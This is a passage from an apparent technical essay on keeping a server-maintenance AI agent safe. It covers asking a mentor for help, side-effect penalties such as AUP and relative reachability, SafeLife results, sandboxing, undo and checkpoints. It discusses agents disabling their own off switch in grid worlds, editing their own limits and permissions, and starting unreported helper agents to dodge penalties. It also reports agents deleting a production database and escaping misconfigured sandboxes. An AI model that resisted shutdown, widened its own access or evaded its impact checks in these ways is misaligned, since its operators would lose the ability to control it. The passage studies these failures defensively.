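Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count such early mistakes in full. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which can be low even when the average payoff is close to 1. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus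 its own.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns from the mentor's answers, which carry over to similar situations. If the agent takes the mentor's action from one situation and uses it in another, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice there by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this help, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. An example with *L* = 1 shows why:

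1. The agent faces a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1, and may ask 1,000 questions.
2. Divide the range into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others.
3. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe in the middle. On average, the chance is 1 in 40,000.
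4. The agent's questions reach at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes.
5. Its chance of survival is about e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000, because 450,000 ÷ 40,000 = 11.25.

No single mistake here is very dangerous. The agent could ask 10,000 questions instead, but there is a worse case with more sections. The agent avoids near-certain catastrophe only if the number of questions it asks grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A worse case would then need so many sections that the mistakes would be too small to add up to near-certain catastrophe.

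### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The argument relies on a mentor whose rule can be as complicated as the results of 10,000 coin tosses, but real mentors may follow simpler rules. Suppose the mentor deletes logs older than some cutoff, which is a whole number of days from 7 to 90. A learner that rules out at least half of the remaining cutoffs with each mistake will make at most six mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best possible learner would make on the hardest sequence of situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that if this number is finite, the agent can be both safe and increasingly independent.

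If the cutoff can be any fraction of a day, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because logs can keep turning up closer and closer to the cutoff. But cutoffs still meet a weaker condition, which is having a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the possible rules can give every combination of answers. It is 1 for cutoffs, since no cutoff deletes a newer log and keeps an older one. A finite VC dimension is enough if no narrow range of situations comes up much more often than it would if all situations were equally likely.

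Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with which the agent learns a rule from the mentor's answers and occasionally asks a question at random. The agent also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. Learning the rule limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each. As the planned number of rounds grows, both the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks questions go to zero. The agent has to know in advance what kind of rule the mentor follows, and it is only about as safe as the mentor.

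### Agents that also have a job to do

An agent could avoid every catastrophe by never deleting anything, but then it would free no disk space. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that seek reward. They give the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Unless the agent can ask for help, it can only learn which is which by trying one.

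They compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent wipes the server in the first minute, the loss counts at every later step. The agent can fall short by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, or by choosing worse actions in the states it is in. They prove that over *T* steps the total shortfall is at most *T* + 1 times the agent's regret at avoiding catastrophe, here measured by adding the payoffs instead of multiplying them. Since that regret goes to zero as *T* grows, so does the average shortfall per step.

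The number of questions is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps, but often only slightly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions for *n* = 1, 534,000 for *n* = 10 and 934,000 for *n* = 100. Describing a server takes far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting the agent with existing data so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

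### When the maintenance agent should ask

A builder can get a usable rule from a much simpler calculation. Suppose that deleting an unneeded file is worth 30 minutes of somebody's time, and that a question costs the mentor 5 minutes. Let *p* be the probability that somebody needs the file and *L* the loss from deleting it in that case, also in minutes. If the mentor always answers correctly, the choices are worth

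- delete at once: 30(1 − *p*) − *pL*
- ask first: 30(1 − *p*) − 5
- leave the file alone: 0.

Asking is better than deleting when *pL* is more than 5, and better than leaving the file alone when 30(1 − *p*) is more than 5. In the table, restoring a file from backup takes an hour, while losing an encryption key means losing 2,000 hours of work.

| File | Chance that somebody needs it | Loss if so (minutes) | Delete at once | Ask first | Best choice |
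|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program cache | 1% | 60 | 29.1 | 24.7 | Delete |
| Old reports | 20% | 60 | 12 | 19 | Ask |
| Unlabelled file, possibly the only copy of a key | 0.1% | 120,000 | −90 | 25 | Ask |
| Current project files | 90% | 60 | −51 | −2 | Leave alone |

The agent should consider asking once *p* is above 1 in 12 for files that somebody can restore, or above 1 in 24,000 for a possible key. An agent that asks only when it is unsure would probably delete the unlabelled file, because it is 99.9% sure that nobody needs it.

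The calculation undervalues questions whose answers can be reused. If one answer covers 20 similar folders, the question takes only 15 seconds per folder, and the threshold for asking about restorable files drops from about 8% to 0.4%.

### How asking goes wrong

A mentor may not recognise the danger. Suppose he wrongly approves one in five deletions of needed files. Asking about the possible key then has an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.2 × 120,000 = 24 minutes, which reduces the value of asking from 25 minutes to about 1. If he wrongly approves any more than that, the agent should leave the file alone without asking.

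It also matters whether the agent asks a person to approve an action or to act in its place. Cohen and colleagues think that blocking is better than mentorship if the person can recognise risky actions, because it interferes less with a successful agent. But they expect that in complex environments a person may fail to see the danger in a sequence of actions that he would never have thought of himself. An administrator asked to approve a forty-line clean-up script may overlook the line that deletes a key. If the agent asks her to free the disk space herself, she will probably use a few commands that she knows well. Having her do the work takes more of her time, so it makes most sense for jobs where a mistake would be permanent.

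An agent can also ask the wrong person, as the one that disabled its email client did.

An agent that relies on familiarity will not ask about a dangerous file that looks like a harmless one. For example, a folder labelled "cache" may contain the agent's login even though it resembles forty others that the agent has safely deleted. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good description of the situation would put such cases far apart, for instance by recording which programs read the folder. Their 2025 proof assumes that the agent measures these distances perfectly, and they concede that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. The Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's production database may have failed this way, if it mistook the storage volume for part of the test system.

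Learning can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for getting things done may come across cases its supervisor misjudges. In Road Runner, the agent found images on which the learned blocker failed. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back from time to time to label new examples as the agent's behaviour changes.

That takes more of the person's time, which is already scarce. If the maintenance agent tries 100 new commands a day and asks about each, the questions take more than eight hours. At Mentee's rate of 6.7%, they would take about half an hour, but a rate from a toy grid can't be assumed to hold on a server. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games. A person who answers a hundred questions a day is also likely to start approving commands without reading them, which raises the error rate in the calculation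 above.

In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of this work to a second learning agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over if both agents fail. People have less to monitor, but the second agent may miss some mistakes, as the Road Runner blocker did.

The operator can save more time by deciding the clear cases for the maintenance agent in advance. The agent may delete files in named cache folders that the operator has checked, but may never delete keys or its own directory. It asks before deleting anything else, and if nobody answers, it leaves the file in place and reports how soon the disk will fill up.

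## Predicting side effects and penalising them

If an operator forbids the maintenance agent to delete keys, the agent still has to notice when one of its plans would delete them. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes how a planner (a program that chooses a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out) could check for this. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent with orders to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape.

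### Conditions that a plan may not break

Weld and Etzioni give their planner two kinds of condition. A "dont-disturb" condition, such as that every file still exists or has a copy on tape, has to hold throughout the plan. A "restore" condition only has to hold again at the end, so an agent that decompresses old mail to search it must compress it afterwards. Dont-disturb conditions override the user's request, and the request overrides restore conditions. The agent should therefore refuse to free space if the only way is to delete documents that have no copy, but it may leave a file uncompressed if the request requires it.

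Neither kind of condition requires the agent to fix what was already wrong. If all of a user's files are supposed to be private and one is public at the start, the agent can leave it public. An agent that changes nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb condition, so these conditions never contradict one another.

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each condition. If they clash, it has four options:

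- Disavow: the effect is already true, so the action makes nothing worse. The planner can add a command that makes a folder public if the folder is public now.
- Confront: the effect happens only in certain circumstances, and the planner prevents them. If a clean-up command empties linked folders only when its "follow links" setting is on, the planner first turns the setting off.
- Evade: the planner satisfies the condition in another way, for instance by copying the file to tape before deleting it.
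- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The comparison is quick, unlike R1D1's proofs, because the planner looks only at listed effects and conditions. It plans how to restore things afterwards, so it may already have chosen a method whose effects it can't undo. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in practice, since most computer commands can be reversed by another command.

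Their assumptions are the main limitation. The agent must know everything relevant about the starting state, and nothing but the agent may change the world. Each action also needs a description that states all its effects with certainty, and a script that the agent has just written has no such description.

Current agents have a rough counterpart to these descriptions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these marks are only advisory. A single mark for the whole command line would also help little, since the same tool can list a folder or erase it.

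### Simulating a command before running it

A language-model agent can instead use a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to a command. In *R-WoM* (2025), an agent that operates a computer proposes several actions, and the world model simulates a few steps after each. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) adds a safety test that discards every action whose predicted outcome breaks a stated condition. If no action remains, the planner defers the decision. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals and operating systems, so builders don't need a separate simulator for each.

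It is much less clear that such simulations prevent accidents. *Outcome-Aware Agents* withdrew a result from its first version because the model meant to learn which variables affect which had learned no connections in any run. The test hadn't revealed this because it checked little more than whether setting a variable to a value gives it that value. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a tool for previewing their moves across a frozen lake with holes in it, but found that they failed to use it effectively for foresight.

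*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the environment without producing any informative output. A world model that predicts what the terminal will print could therefore predict the output correctly but miss the loss of the file. *False Prophets* (2026) warns that such an error can let a harmful action through, possibly with disastrous consequences.

Even an imperfect simulator may be worth having. Suppose one new command in 1,000 would be fatal to the maintenance agent, and the simulator catches 90% of the fatal ones. The remaining risk is 1 in 10,000 per command, so an agent that tries 100 new commands a day has an even chance of surviving 69 days, compared with seven days without the simulator. If the simulator also wrongly flags 5% of harmless commands, the operator has to handle about five false alarms a day. These rates are invented, and a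 builder would have to measure the real ones on commands like those the agent runs.

### Penalising effects that nobody named

A simulator predicts what will change, but somebody still has to say which changes are bad. An impact penalty is an attempt to do without that list. In the general form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe, the agent receives at each step

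task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state).

The baseline might be the state of the world when the agent found it, and β sets how much distance from that baseline matters. An agent asked for an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it should walk around a vase rather than break it to save two steps.

A simple measure of distance is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. With this measure, every irreversible action receives the same maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by counting everything the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is γ multiplied by itself once for every step the agent needs to get there, or 0 if it can't. (If chance plays a part,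 R is the best expected value.) Over all *n* states *s*, the penalty is

(1/*n*) × Σₛ max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(current, *s*), 0).

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(*a*) is the discounted total that the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The agent's reward becomes

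task reward − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing).

The maintenance agent might have two ways to free the space taken up by a folder of reports. It can move the folder to another disk, which it can undo in one step, or delete the folder permanently. The reports can therefore be in place, moved or deleted, and the agent can still delete them after moving them. Both measures use γ = 0.9 and doing nothing as the baseline. AUP has two auxiliary goals, one that gives a reward of 1 for each step the reports are in place and another that gives the same reward for each step the space is free. Rewards are counted from the state that the action leads to.

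| | Do nothing | Move the reports | Delete the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of "in place" | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reachability of "moved" | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reachability of "deleted" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.033 | 1.9 ÷ 3 = 0.633 |
| Attainable for "reports in place" | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Attainable for "space free" | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| AUP penalty, scaled | 0 | 2 ÷ 19 = 0.105 | 11 ÷ 19 = 0.579 |

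Suppose deleting the reports earns a reward of 1 and moving them earns 0.8, because moving takes longer. Without a penalty, the agent deletes them. Relative reachability with β = 1 reduces the reward for deleting to 0.367 and for moving to 0.767, while AUP with λ = 1 reduces them to 0.421 and 0.695. With either penalty, the agent moves the reports, although nobody told it that they matter.

The result depends heavily on λ. Below about 0.42, the agent still deletes the reports, and above 7.6 it does nothing. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance. The operator of a server has no such measure. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent begins to do useful work. In the example, an operator who did this would stop a little below 7.6, well above the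 values at which the agent deletes the reports.

The two measures also differ in how much computation they need. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is infeasible for anything more complex than a grid world. AUP needs only one set of values per auxiliary goal.

### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause, and so has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With relative reachability or AUP measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt,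 because nobody can bring the sushi back once the customer has eaten it. A maintenance agent with this baseline might block the program that deletes old logs every night.

Comparing the world with what it would be like if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. In a second level, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A maintenance agent could likewise free ten gigabytes and then fill them with junk, because the disk would have been full if the agent had not acted. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate where it was.

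Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But some effects take time to appear. For example, an agent that schedules a script to run at midnight has changed almost nothing by the next step. The comparison therefore has to project both futures, with the agent idle from then on, until the script has caused damage in one of them.

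This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it let go of the wheel at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives a more alarming version, in which the agent concludes that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. The maintenance agent is in this position when the disk is minutes from full and a full disk would corrupt the database. The agent would receive no penalty if it corrupted the database itself, but AUP would penalise it for saving the database, because AUP counts gains as well as losses.

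A better baseline for the car would be to follow the road. Krakovna and colleagues think this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general, but defining one is easier for a single known job. For example, the operator of the server could measure the agent's actions against a standard emergency routine, such as pausing every program that writes large files.

Chance also makes side effects hard to measure. On a busy server, any command changes the timing of other programs and the exact log contents, so every command might count as equally disruptive under a measure that compared every detail. Arbital makes the same point about the weather. If each action eventually moves every air molecule, the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, so it no longer affects the agent's choice.

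### Tests in grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small levels, several of them from earlier work on side effects. Each level had a hidden 2-point penalty for a particular side effect, and completing the task earned 1 point. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary rewards were 30 random functions. A "yes" in the table means the agent did the best thing possible.

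| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, without planning | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
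| AUP, stepwise baseline, with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the off-switch level, the switch shuts the agent down before it reaches the goal unless the agent disables it within two steps, so the best the agent can do is leave the switch alone and fail at its task. A measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage disabling the switch, because an agent that stays on has more options than one that is off. AUP counts this gain in options as a change and penalises it.

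The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it is on, and the discount factor is 0.996, as Turner and colleagues used. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is the difference, 1. If the agent looked ahead to the shutdown and compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. The version that passed every level looked nine steps ahead, using a perfect model of the level.

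The crate level comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues' 2017 suite of small test environments. Krakovna and colleagues used the level to show the flaw in checking only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Pushing the crate in either direction is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of it, but only one direction leaves the crate stuck in a corner. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best, simple reachability scored 0 with every baseline over 20 runs, while relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1.

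They also repeated the off-switch test and, with the inaction baseline, found the same difference between counting losses and counting all changes. They add that the result doesn't hold in another level of the 2017 suite, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the run. The result therefore depends on how the designer represents being switched off.

### SafeLife

Each of these levels has only a handful of squares and one thing that can go wrong. Wainwright and Eckersley created SafeLife as a harder test. It takes place on a large board that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns earn no points and are fragile,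 so disturbing one cell can destroy a whole pattern several steps later.

To score side effects, SafeLife runs two copies of the board, one in which the agent never acted and one that continues from where the agent stopped. It averages each over 1,000 further steps, which smooths out much of the randomness, and measures how far the green cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh work through a simple case in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. An agent places a cell beside a stable green pattern and destroys the pattern, which removes four of the board's seven green cells and gives a score of 4/7. Leaving all the patterns alone scores 0 and destroying them all scores 1, although an agent that causes many new green cells to grow can score above 1.

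Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward. They had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the reward. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without any penalty.

| Task | Task reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
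|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

It is impressive that one meaningless goal helped at all. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to reach, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But an agent with a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from the starting board, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks, though it also earned less reward. The cruder penalty failed in the last task, where cells kept changing by themselves and the agent usually earned nothing. That task is the most like a server, so its result is the best argument for AUP. At high values of λ, the AUP agent stopped moving.

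AUP limits what the agent does only after it has learned the values, and 100,000 random commands would wreck most real servers long before then, so a builder would have to train the agent on a copy. More training doesn't always reduce side effects either. Burden and colleagues trained SafeLife agents without a penalty for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and found that side effects did not always rise or fall steadily with other measures of the agents' behaviour. The overview *Negative side effects* suggests one reason is that clumsy agents break things, while very capable ones may use up resources that others need.

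### Impact penalties for language-model agents

A language-model agent has no table of states, and nobody can calculate what it could achieve for every random goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's formula but replace the attainable values with scores from other models. Each of these overseers scores every action the agent is considering, along with a cautious baseline action. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores:

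Σᵢ |qᵢ(*a*) − qᵢ(baseline action)|.

After each step, the weight λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the share of harmful steps that the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless steps to offset the increase from one harmful step, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful steps at or below one in 20.

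One test used text adventure games that label unethical choices, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. In one game, the unpenalised player made avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49.0. Always choosing the least harmful action reduced the rate to 0% and the reward to 35.0. The rate of harmful choices also stayed close to the target in a test with coding agents.

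The method keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline but no longer measures lost options. Each overseer in the games judged one ethical question, such as honesty or harm, so somebody had again named what to look for. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method assumes a harmless baseline action, needs someone to report the harm, and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that wipes its server will raise λ only after the server is gone. Every harmless step before that lowers λ, making the agent overconfident in the same way that having survived so far does.

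*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) directly penalised one specific side effect, harm to an absent team's work. Language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which were traps that could cause this harm. With the penalty, the share of trap favours that did damage fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. Telling the agents which errors their earlier changes had caused appeared to work better, because they could keep helping in safer ways.

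### Whose options the penalty protects

A penalty on lost options discourages self-destruction even if nobody has listed it as an effect to avoid. In the example of the reports, a command that destroyed the agent would reduce both attainable values to 0. The change is 10 + 9 = 19, which is 1 after scaling, so the penalty is the full λ. The same arithmetic had an unwanted result in the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues. Reaching the goal ended the run and removed all the agent's options, so whenever λ was above 1, the agent did not finish.

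The stepwise baseline also separates accidents from shutdown by an operator, a distinction that a self-preserving agent needs. If an operator is about to stop the agent, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so accepting it carries no penalty, while avoiding it counts as a large change. This works only if the agent predicts the shutdown correctly and counts gains as well as losses as changes.

AUP gives other people much less protection. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) states that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. Burden and colleagues use a crop-spraying drone to illustrate different kinds of side effect. If the drone damages itself and can no longer fly, it loses most of its options, but if it sprays a passer-by with chemicals, it may lose none. Similarly, the agent on the server can publish a password file and still do everything it could do before.

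Even the low-penalty option in the example can hurt somebody. If only the agent can read the other disk, it gets a penalty of 0.105 for moving the reports, while their owner loses them all. The designer could add an auxiliary goal of keeping the reports available to her, and Turner and colleagues expect goals related to the task to work better than random ones. But AUP would still measure how well the agent could achieve that goal if it tried. Since the agent could give her the reports back in one step, its penalty for never doing so would be small.

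### Damage done by a second agent

Arbital describes an objection it credits to Stuart Armstrong. Suppose two maintenance agents share a server, and each will take over the whole job if the other stops. If the first agent deletes the reports, it receives no penalty, because the second would otherwise have deleted them and so they are gone in the first agent's baseline too. The same applies to the second agent. An agent working alone could create the same situation by building a backup agent.

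One reply is to use a baseline in which all the operator's agents do nothing. The penalty for the deletion then applies to each agent, whichever of them carries it out. This seems right for agents that the operator knows about, but it doesn't cover a helper that one of them has started without telling anybody.

For such helpers, the designer can rely on predicting both futures. A helper keeps working while the agent that started it is idle, so its deletions appear in only one future, and the agent is penalised when it starts the helper. The prediction has to reach far enough ahead and be right about what the helper will do, which is difficult if the helper is itself a language model. This method would also let a helper do anything to other people, as long as it left the first agent's options unchanged. Penalising the agent for its impact across later tasks as well is risky, as Arbital points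 out, because the agent could then reduce its penalties by influencing its operators to give it smaller tasks.

A dont-disturb condition is more dependable for the maintenance agent. The operator can forbid the agent to start any program that outlasts the current command, or to pass its credentials to another program, without predicting what the helper would have done.

Arbital also suggests a more modest use for an impact measure: deciding what the agent should ask its operators about. For example, the maintenance agent could ask before running any command with a scaled penalty above 0.05. It would then ask before moving or deleting the reports, but not before clearing a cache that refills itself. An error in λ would no longer matter, because the operator would decide. Commands that send data off the server need a named condition of their own, since their penalty may be close to zero however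 much harm they do.

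## Limiting the damage by isolation, undo and automatic takeover

An impact penalty only covers changes that the agent predicts, so an operator also needs measures that limit damage nobody predicted. These include keeping the agent away from most of the server, making its changes easy to undo, and handing control to a simpler program before the server reaches a dangerous state.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

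A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where programs can reach only what the operator has put inside. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends both for language-model agents. Its sandbox contains only the files and access keys a task needs, and the model receives dummy keys in place of the real ones. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets each command write only to a temporary copy of the working folder and blocks the network unless a tool declares that it needs access. The operating system enforces these limits without working out what the code would do, so they hold even for scripts that nobody has read.

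The agent should not have write access to its own backups, logs or limits. If it can delete the backups, one mistaken command can destroy them along with the original files, as happened at PocketOS. Having a second machine log in to the agent's server and fetch the copies is safer, because the server then holds no password for the backups. The agent can send its log entries to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. If the agent can edit its own disk quota or list of permitted commands, it may do so because that is the quickest way to finish the job. Chen and colleagues adopt an old principle from computer security that the program enforcing the limits must monitor every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to check.

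An agent can't be completely isolated and still be useful. Patil and colleagues note that containers aren't enough when the user wants a change to the real system. The maintenance agent, for example, has to delete real files. One of Chen and colleagues' test cases is a clean-up command that stays inside its permitted folder but deletes many files there, which an ordinary sandbox would allow. People also set sandboxes up wrongly, and in 2026 misconfigured tests let AI laboratories' agents reach real systems. An operator can look for such gaps by trying, from inside the sandbox, to read the key and to contact an outside address.

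### Reversible, compensable and final actions

The operator needs to know whether damage that a sandbox doesn't prevent can be undone. An action is reversible if somebody can restore exactly what was there before. It is compensable if a second action can make up for the first, perhaps with some loss, and final if neither is possible.

| What the agent does | Kind of action | How to make it good |
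|---|---|---|
| Moves reports to another disk | Reversible | Move them back |
| Rents extra storage | Compensable | Cancel and pay for the days used |
| Stops the nightly report program | Compensable | Restart it and run the missed report late |
| Deletes the only copy of an encryption key | Final | Nothing |
| Emails a log containing passwords to another company | Final | Change the passwords, though the company has still seen the log |

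*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must already be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The same command can therefore be irreversible on one server but reversible on another that keeps copies.

Of 536 agent tools rated on a five-level scale, 203 change something, and 115 of those fell into the most severe class. Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft labels with AI help and agreed with only 75. He rated most of the others as more severe, so where the draft labels are wrong, they may well understate the severity.

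Patil and colleagues built their 2024 system around undo because they think people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check code before it runs. The agent acts first, and the user then keeps the result or reverses it. If a service offers no undo, the system can sometimes create one, for instance by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. If it can't, they rely on "damage confinement", such as letting the agent read email but not send it. Undo works well only for mistakes that the user notices while the saved copy still exists.

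### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent and its surroundings can return to. To make one, the system waits until no command is running, then saves the files, the memory of the running programs and the agent's conversation. After a failure, it stops everything and restores all three together.

Restoring only part of a server's saved state can leave the server in a state that never existed. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if a rollback restores the files but not the programs' memory, the two no longer match. A database might then keep using the contents of a table that is no longer on the disk. Common tools save only one of the two. According to *DeltaBox*, ordinary file-system snapshots take 10 to 100 milliseconds but leave out the memory, while virtual machine snapshots made with Firecracker take 0.2 to 2 seconds and leave out the files.

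*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) observes that many agent systems save only the conversation, which misses changes in the operating system. Its system checks what each turn changed and saves only what recovery would need. The abstract, reposted by Kavli, reports that the share of correct recoveries rose from 8%, when only the conversation was saved, to 100%, and that run time stayed within 1.9% of a run without faults. More than 75% of turns left nothing that needed saving.

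Simpler methods are slower. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) copied a 250 MB project folder before each risky command and recovered from all 20 induced failures. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. The paper reports 14.5% overhead, but these times imply 39%.

How often to save depends on what a checkpoint costs and how often something fails. Let *C* be the time one checkpoint takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so failures cost a further share of *T*/(2*M*). The total, *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*), is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974:

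*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*).

If a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and failures are 8 hours (28,800 seconds) apart on average, then *T* = √(2 × 10 × 28,800) ≈ 759 seconds, or about 12.6 minutes.

| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16.7% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| 12.6 minutes | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 hours | 0.1% | 12.5% | 12.6% |

With a checkpoint that takes only 10 milliseconds, the best interval falls to 24 seconds and the total cost to less than 0.1%.

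Young's formula assumes that failures happen at random and that somebody notices them immediately. An agent's mistakes are partly predictable because they happen when it runs commands that change something, so the operator should add a checkpoint before any command that looks risky. (Inspect, the testing tool of the UK government's AI Security Institute, can save a checkpoint every few turns instead of every few minutes.) But people often notice mistakes late. If an hour passes before anyone sees that a file is missing, the last four checkpoints also lack it, so the operator has to keep older ones. Full copies of 250 MB every 12.6 minutes add up to about 28 GB a day, and on a server that is short of space, the maintenance agent would probably delete them first.

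### Transactions

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Databases have used transactions for decades, and Cordon applies them to everything an agent does in the course of a task:

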